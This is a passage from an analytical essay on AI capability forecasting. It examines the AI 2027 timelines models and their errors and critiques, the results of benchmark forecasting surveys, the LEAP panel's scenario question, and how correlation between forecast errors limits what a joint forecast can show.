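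Lifland and Jurkovic were right not to treat the gaps as independent, since the same few people estimated them all and could easily have misjudged them in the same direction. But the chance of very early arrival depends heavily on the correlation, which they chose by judgement. Someone who accepted all of Lifland's gap estimates but used a correlation of 0.3 would find arrival in 2027 noticeably less likely.

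The lognormal shape also affects FutureSearch's figures. The median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of the ends of its interval, and FutureSearch's stated medians are mostly higher than that. For feedback loops, the interval of 1.7 to 58 months implies a median of about 10 months, but the stated median is 18.3. The stated medians for the last six gaps add up to 62 months, compared with 46 for the implied medians. If the simulation used only the intervals, as the description of the method suggests, it treated FutureSearch's forecasters as considerably more optimistic than they were.

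### Faster research shortens the total

The model then converts months of 2024-style progress into calendar time. It assumes that better algorithms and more computing power each produced half of AI progress in 2024, and that AI systems speed up only the work on algorithms. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with an interval of 2.5 to 40. The speed-up grows exponentially as the system crosses the gaps.

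Suppose algorithmic progress is 1.1 times its normal speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the extra speed (the multiplier minus 1) to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the multiplier should then be

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^0.5 ≈ 1.87

The published code left out the subtraction, so the whole multiplier grew exponentially and reached 3.06 at the halfway point. The forecasters disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it shifted the model's median by about nine months.

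Lifland's seven medians add up to 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 rate. In a simplified calculation with the multipliers above, that progress takes about 28 calendar months under the intended formula and about 22 under the faulty one. The speed-up applies to every gap, so an error in it shifts the whole forecast in one direction. The correlation of 0.7 doesn't account for this, because it only covers errors about the gaps themselves.

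Other settings instead make the forecast date later. The model halves the growth in computing power from 2029, on the assumption that investment can't keep rising as fast, and it slows the growth of the human research workforce from about 2028. As a last step, it moves the date a few months earlier, because companies have new systems before the public does.

### The model's answer and the forecasters' own

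Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch each published the model's output along with an "all-things-considered" forecast that allows for whatever the model leaves out.

| Forecaster | Gaps model: median (80% interval) | All things considered: median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
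| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All three moved their medians later. According to Schwarz, FutureSearch did so mainly because governments might intervene, a war or similar crisis might disrupt the industry, and AI companies might stumble or put their efforts elsewhere. Most of these problems would delay progress on every gap at once. Jurkovic's final interval is narrower than his gaps model's, which is odd because the final forecast includes more sources of uncertainty. His simpler model, whose interval ended in 2033, may have pulled the upper end down.

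In August 2026, Lifland wrote that his adjusted median of 2030 looked closer to the truth than the model's output of December 2028. He wrote that he had made the adjustment because of "unknown unknowns"; he had no specific list of faults in mind. The coding error, which had made the model's date too early, turned out to be one of those unknowns.

The AI 2027 scenario, as distinct from these medians, has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said this was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to early 2028. The group kept the original date partly because rewriting the story would have been a lot of work and partly because 2027 was still roughly the most likely year in each scenario author's forecast.

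The most likely year can come well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. In Lifland's original gaps model, the most likely year was 2027, but the median was December 2028. Lifland acknowledged in the interview that vague statements are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but defended the detail as a way to think through a possibility, even if that particular story is unlikely. That is reasonable, but readers who took the title as a prediction of the expected date overestimated the group members' confidence.

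### Objections to the gaps

The most thorough criticism came from a computational physicist who worked through the model's code in mid-2025. He first objected that nobody can test the gaps, since they describe the shortcomings of systems that don't exist yet. Lifland and Jurkovic partly concede this, saying that no existing benchmark could show when a system has crossed each gap, because systems at that level would already have mastered every relevant benchmark.

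Lifland replied that leaving out important factors for lack of data would produce a worse forecast, and that he knew of no better model. The first point is sound, because a forecast that ignored feedback loops would implicitly set that gap to zero. The second is weaker, because the best available model can still deserve little confidence. In December 2025, he and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

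Some of the estimates also conflicted. To estimate the gap for engineering complexity, Lifland assumed that time horizons would double every three months once systems could handle month-long projects. But the model already had them doubling that fast when systems mastered RE-Bench, five doublings earlier. In the version where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, those five doublings would have cut the doubling time to about 1.8 months. Fixing this would shorten the gap, so the mistake made Lifland's forecast slightly later.

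Similarly, the published curve for RE-Bench scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but instead of that curve the simulation used intervals that the forecasters had set by judgement. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The critic added that the curve depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2 and would otherwise level off near the scores already achieved. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that a ceiling as low as 0.5 made no sense because METR's reference solutions score 1.0. They agreed that they should have explained the adjustment, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

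A third group of objections concerned settings that had no uncertainty at all. The 10% reduction per doubling was one of them, though it had dramatic consequences in the simpler model. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, all the later doublings together take a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, whether it begins at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this kind of growth a probability of 40% to 45%. The critic found another accelerating curve that fitted METR's data about equally well but reached a horizon of only a few months by 2030. The choice between the two curves could not be made from the data available in 2025, and it mattered more than the uncertainty in most of the other inputs.

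The gaps model was less sensitive to this choice because it used the curve for only about five doublings. Following another reader's suggestions, Lifland revised both models in May 2025 and listed how much each change moved the gaps model's median.

| Change in May 2025 | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 8 months later |
| New forecast of growth in the research workforce | 4 months later |
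| New forecast of growth in computing power | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress due to software | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doubling times shrink | 1 month later |
| Rising chance of accelerating growth at longer horizons | 1 month earlier |
| Larger starting share for software | 3 months earlier |

Together, the changes moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030. Treating the fixed 10% as uncertain moved it by only a month. The largest effect came from a change to the model's structure, and ranges around the inputs can't account for a mistake there.

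The wide intervals allowed for at least one mistake. In December 2025 Lifland reported that he had combined cost and speed incorrectly. Combining them correctly would have given 0.7 years (about 8 months) on one set of data and 1.9 years (about 23 months) on another, compared with his median of 6.9 months. Both figures are well inside his interval of 1 to 48 months.

### Gaps that nobody has listed

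Critics also doubted that anyone can list all the gaps in advance. People once expected that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess at the highest level. When machines did so, it became obvious how many other abilities they lacked. If this pattern continues, systems that cross all seven gaps will turn out to lack other abilities that a superhuman coder needs.

Lifland agreed that forecasters should take the precedent seriously but thought this case was different. With most earlier benchmarks, people could tell at the time that a perfect score would fall far short of general intelligence, whereas RE-Bench's tasks are much like the target job. One critic suggested that the ability to come up with new ideas was missing from the list. Lifland replied that a superhuman coder doesn't need much of this ability, and that AI systems already have it to some extent.

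The model allows for surprises through its last gap. Lifland gave it a median of 5.5 months, less than a quarter of the total for the last six gaps, while FutureSearch gave it 14.7 months. Schwarz's leading candidate for such a surprise was communication, since a team of agents has to decide who does what and then fit the pieces together. A single gap may still be too simple to represent unknown obstacles. If there are several, they could appear one after another, and each would also raise doubts about the estimates for the other gaps.

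### From gaps to a single scale

At the end of 2025, the group behind the scenario, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced both models with a new one. The new model's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder.

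The new model estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) an automated coder needs. At first, it based this estimate on an assumed time horizon for such a system. This avoids adding up a list of guesses, but the required time horizon still has to account for the differences between test tasks and real work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that this requirement is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one after seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

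| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Early 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The two men disagreed by about two years throughout, but their medians moved together, first later and then earlier. They were responding to the same evidence, so if it was misleading, it would have affected both forecasts.

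Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to locate the automated coder. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the time remaining is

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

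Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates put the automated coder about 21 months away, in roughly May 2028. The current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of about 4 in a survey. The formula gives 33 months with a starting uplift of 1.2 and 13 months with a starting uplift of 4.

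All three methods produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the methods share a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, and an error in it would move all three dates together. The same people also chose the inputs, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had looked at the results of a simple uplift model before he set his own values.

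Halstead, the third forecaster, had a version of the model that gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. He also suggested that reliability and honesty might hold back automated coding if they improve more slowly than technical skill and technical skill can't substitute for them. In that case, growth in uplift could slow after being steady for years.

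### Grading the pace

The group has also compared the pace of real events with the scenario's. If events continue at a steady fraction of the scenario's pace, that fraction gives another forecast of when its later events will happen. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the figure varied a lot between measures.

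| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench score had started at 72%, so it rose about a fifth as much as predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had publicized. That curve contained an error and didn't represent the model's simulations.

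The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers the lower range because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. By August 2026 it had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Kokotajlo calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

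Such calculations apply a single pace to everything, although revenue had been slightly ahead of schedule and coding uplift well behind it. The automated coder depends much more directly on uplift than on revenue. The forecasters also graded their own predictions and had a good deal of discretion over which ones to include.

### The November 2026 estimates

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that these estimates put AI's effect on research speed five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, that measure had been one of the furthest behind.

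All the update's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a harder target than an automated coder, and in August even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion.

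METR's estimate is uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi reports a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and notes that the public version of METR's report omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions. In a second post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are treating a real possibility as the default.

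In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI systems can handle in real work are much shorter than those they can handle on METR's benchmark. From June to October, the length of the tasks they could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to avoid because a program has to be able to score the answers.

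Both findings could be true, since METR studied Anthropic, which hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. AI could also speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks while failing at long, vague ones. In that case, most of the feedback-loops gap, for which FutureSearch's estimate was three times Lifland's, would remain.

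## How past forecasts of several measures turned out

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a survey asking people to forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. At least some of the questions were answered by 421 people. The last column below is calculated from figures Epoch AI reports.

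| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain as a share of the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench and OSWorld. Scores on four of the five benchmarks reached the median forecast, so a prediction that all five would do so would have been wrong, even though most of the medians were close.

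Even when the median forecasts are good, at least one benchmark usually falls short. If each of the five benchmarks has a 50% chance of reaching its median forecast, all five do so 3% of the time if they are independent and 17% of the time in the one-factor model with a correlation of 0.5. The chance that exactly four do so is 16% if they are independent and 17% at a correlation of 0.5, so the 2025 result of four out of five fits both assumptions about equally well.

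Two of the four successes were so narrow that they depended on how the organisers measured the results. The final RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other strong systems might have done better. The final FrontierMath score comes from Epoch AI's own tests, which often give lower results than OpenAI's. For example, the o3 model scored about 25% in OpenAI's tests and about 19% in Epoch AI's.

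The FrontierMath median also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The median for the two groups combined was off by less than a point.

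The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, had the largest error. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Someone who expected a gain of 27 points would have forecast 72% from the correct starting point, still 10 points below the actual score. Epoch AI read the written explanations as suggesting that some respondents ignored the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

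Many forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly to about 90%, as scores often do once a benchmark is half solved. Epoch AI put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10% and doubted that faulty questions had held scores down. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so the median forecast of 88% may have been higher than a system could score without having seen the answers.

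### Whether the ranges were wide enough

About four in ten respondents also gave 80% intervals. Epoch AI counted how many of these intervals contained the outcome, including those for two questions about AI's wider effects.

| Question | Intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Revenue of AI companies | 58% |
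| Public concern | 73% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, almost exactly what it should be. This is much better than Carlini's readers did with their 90% intervals, though the people who chose to give an interval may have been more careful than the rest. Some forecasters were still careless, giving forecasts for RE-Bench above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks.

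The 81% average is also less reliable than it looks, because the 684 intervals cover only five outcomes. If the best SWE-bench score had been 95% instead of 80.9%, many intervals would have missed at once, and the average would have been noticeably lower.

These results don't show whether respondents were well calibrated about all five benchmarks together. If hits on different benchmarks were independent, about 35% of respondents would have had all five outcomes inside their intervals. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from about 6% to 70%. These figures treat the same people as having answered every question, which is only roughly true. The individual responses would show the real share, but Epoch AI's summary gives only the share for each benchmark.

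AI Digest compared people's answers across questions and found that most were positively correlated, so someone who forecast a high score on one benchmark tended to forecast high scores on the others. These correlations reflect differences in how much progress forecasters expect overall. They don't show that results on different benchmarks tend to be above or below expectations together.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

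The survey's respondents expected faster progress than most people do. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

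Even these respondents greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One cause was an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold from there, while many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, so most of the error would have remained even with the right starting figure.

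Forecasters made the opposite mistake about public concern, overestimating how much it would grow. The median forecast was that the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem would rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose only to about 0.6%. A prediction that AI would become more capable, earn more money and alarm the public would have been right about the first two and wrong about the third.

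Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of four risks from its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 40% for persuasion. Epoch AI counts the first three as having happened. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, so a joint forecast that all four ratings would rise could not have been settled. For a while, AI Digest also expected OpenAI's new rating system to make the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats unanswerable.

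### Forecasts that were much too low

Forecasters did far worse over longer periods. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had known answers. Four of those were about AI performance on MATH, the benchmark of competition problems; MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge; QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts; and the Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the institute's figures for the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened.

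| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. Judging either group by these products would be unfair, because they assume independence and nobody's forecast is known to have implied them. It is fairer to use the upper limit on the joint probability, which is the lowest of the four individual probabilities. That limit is 2.3% for the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% for the experts'. Both groups' single-capability forecasts were therefore too low to allow a good joint forecast, whatever they believed about correlation.

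Both groups were too optimistic about some climate technology. Besides expecting cheaper hydrogen, the superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Raising every technology forecast in response to the AI results would have made the climate forecasts worse.

The tournament also gives little evidence that skilled forecasters are more accurate than simple rules. Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending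 the trend.

Experts in the institute's newer panel, LEAP, have made similar mistakes. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, 2026).

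That result is a little less impressive than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier systems had solved one each, but three different problems between them. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. The problems also change over time, but the institute will count the 33% when it settles the question.

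### From almost nothing to almost everything

By September 2026, scores on some much harder benchmarks had risen from almost zero to near the maximum. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different sets, because Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43.

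The other case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Around the test's release in March 2026, the highest score among leading systems was 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test setup and 99.9% in a setup with memory-management features that OpenAI designed, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other systems.

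Large gains on very different tests can arrive together in a single system, as they did in 2026, so such a combination is not too unlikely to consider. But these examples attract attention because the scores rose so much. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current systems fail, and the tasks that systems keep failing get little press coverage. The five AI Digest benchmarks are a fairer sample because the organisers chose them before anyone knew the results.

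*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert expected a score of 75% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Most of these forecasts look much too low, since the score on the hardest tier reached 97.6% in 2026.

### Whether wider use kept up

Progress in how people use AI has been less even. Revenue grew faster than the AI Digest forecasters expected, so customers find these systems useful. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of companies reporting any effect on their profits stayed at 37%.

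Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). A forecast of both better coding scores and much more useful software would have done worse than a forecast of better scores alone.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the slower rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports this view, with revenue as the main counterexample. The AI 2027 gradings are similarly mixed, with revenue slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025 and coding uplift well behind it.

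Measures of use are also harder to forecast because their starting points are uncertain. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The experts saw a current figure of 2% when they answered, but a later version of the same research put it between 1.6% and 6.6%. The forecast therefore implies growth of anywhere from less than threefold to more than elevenfold.

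### Three scenarios for 2030

Some forecasts combine many capabilities into one description of the future. In its first survey, LEAP gave its members three such descriptions for the end of 2030. In these descriptions, an AI system has a capability if it is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Outperforms or equals every freelance engineer |
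| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Helps laboratories make rapid, modest improvements | Cuts years of research to months or less |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept, with normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Driving | Still can't drive everywhere a person can | Drives anywhere a typical driver can | Also drives off-road, and is 99.9% safer than people |
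| Household robots | Make coffee in some modern homes, slowly and with some help | Work in any American home as well as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Members predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues first presented the 23% as a probability, and the institute's announcement did not even mention that the scenario only had to be the closest match.

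One objection in Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) was about that missing condition. If AI systems in 2030 write software better than any human but household robots still need help making coffee, panel members might well choose the rapid scenario, although much of it would be false. The chance that the whole rapid scenario comes true is no higher than the chance of a robot that can fix plumbing anywhere in the world, and that chance could easily be well below 23%.

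Bouchard's other main complaint was that a share of votes isn't a probability at all. A polling model may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and still give that candidate an 80% chance of winning. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), worked out how much this could matter by separating three questions that the institute had mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress?
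- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" more often than the other scenarios?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance might expect the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. For that person, the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

The best answer to the question about shares depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise the square of the error, the best answer is the average over all possible futures, which titotal puts at about 35% in a similar example. If they penalise the size of the error, the best answer is the median, about 20%. LEAP uses squared errors, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

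The reasoning can also run backwards, from a reported share to a belief. If a forecaster expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, a share b when it isn't, and an average share s, the probability of rapid progress is

(s − b) / (a − b)

With an average share of 23%, the forecaster's probability is 4% if a is 90% and b is 20%, 21% if a is 90% and b is 5%, and 26% if a is 60% and b is 10%. We can't tell which of these probabilities the experts believed without knowing how much they trusted the rest of the panel.

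The institute accepted part of the criticism. One of the report's authors quickly agreed that the results should mention the best match, but at first defended presenting them as probabilities. After more discussion with titotal, the team reworded the result as a predicted share of the panel. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, argued that the change didn't affect any of the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several kinds of evidence.

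The institute chose this awkward question because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A direct question about rapid progress would then have no agreed answer and couldn't be scored, but a vote by the panel would produce an answer. Karger added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what that expert thinks others will conclude. These are good reasons to ask the question, but the answer still isn't a probability. titotal suggested asking both questions, so that one answer shows what experts believe and the other can be scored.

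The dispute about the slow scenario is harder to settle. Bouchard thought it was far too ambitious for the lowest option, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Labelling such a scenario "slow" may make respondents think faster progress is normal. The report's author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that a respondent who expects even less can still choose it as the closest match. Both may be right about different rows of the table. By 2025 AI could already do much of the slow scenario's writing, but the robots were still some way off. Measuring how much the labels affected the answers would require a second version of the question with a lower bottom option.

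### Several feats from one system

Metaculus avoids the problem of the closest match by listing exact requirements. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI requires one system to do four things:

- convince judges in a typed conversation that it is human
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages
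- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on the exam or describe what it is doing in the game. On Metaculus' question list of July 2026, the median date from about 1,800 forecasters was August 2028.

This was a year after AI systems had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, so forecasters are unlikely to be waiting for school mathematics. The date depends on whichever requirement is met last, and on details of the requirements that have little to do with ability. For instance, the system must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to guarantee for a model that learned from much of the internet. Developers may also have no commercial reason to test their best models on a 1984 video game.

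Faster benchmark progress doesn't necessarily bring forecast dates forward. The median forecast for Metaculus' stricter question, about the first general AI system, was three months later in July 2026 than in August 2025, even though scores on some of the hardest benchmarks had risen enormously in between. That question includes physical tasks such as assembling a model car, so forecasters who expect robotics to come last have little reason to change their dates when AI gets better at mathematics. Alternatively, Metaculus users may not have updated enough. Only the date when such a system arrives can show which explanation is right.

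### Why five hits are not five confirmations

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. It says this would "naively" suggest AI is on track to reach that level in 2030, but respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly higher, though the difference was well within chance. People can also agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much ability those scores represent.

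The five benchmarks also contain less evidence than five unrelated forecasts would. Suppose each forecast error has the same variance σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n errors is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent errors it would be σ² / n. The effective number, meaning the number of independent errors whose average would be just as precise, is therefore

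n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five benchmarks and a correlation ρ of 0.6, the effective number of benchmarks is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 5 benchmarks | For 20 benchmarks | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
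| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 0.6 is only an example. For a count of hits, the relevant correlation is between the yes-or-no outcomes, which is lower than the correlation between the forecast errors. If the errors follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6 and each forecast is a median, the outcomes have a correlation of about 0.41, and five hits provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones.

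In the AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified made 78% of its expected gain and Cybench made 174%, so the benchmarks didn't all move together. But one year of results is too little to estimate the correlation between their errors reliably. On average, the five benchmarks made 119% of their expected gains. The extra 19% could come from a shared pace of progress that surprised people on every benchmark, from a few unrelated surprises, or from a habit of forecasting slightly too low. Separating these explanations requires several years of results, because each year provides only one example of the shared pace. If errors in different years are independent and the correlation within a year is 0.6, ten years of forecasts on five benchmarks would give about as much information as 15 independent forecasts.

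Testing joint probabilities would take even longer. If the forecasts for the five skills each have an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is 33% if they are independent and 51% if their correlation is 0.5. Telling these two cases apart with any confidence would take about 30 separate sets of five forecasts, each set with its own shared conditions. At one set a year, that would take until the 2050s.

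## Building a joint forecast

Forecasters can't yet tell from past results how strongly AI capabilities depend on each other, so they have to use judgement for that part of a joint forecast, usually in one of three ways.

| Method | What the forecaster supplies | What the calculation gives | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional questions | The chance of each capability, given that the earlier ones arrived | The chance that all of them arrive | Answers that contradict each other |
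| Common causes | Chances for shared drivers such as investment, and for each capability given those drivers | The chance of any combination, and how news about a driver changes it | A missing driver |
| Correlated simulation | A full range for each capability, and the correlations between them | Chances and dates for any target | Correlations that are too low, above all for extreme outcomes |

### Asking conditional questions

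Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that coding, planning and low running costs all reach their thresholds by the end of 2030. She estimates the chance that coding does, then the chance that planning does if coding has, then the chance that low costs do if both have, and multiplies the three. A day later, without looking at her first answers, she repeats the process in reverse order, starting with low costs.

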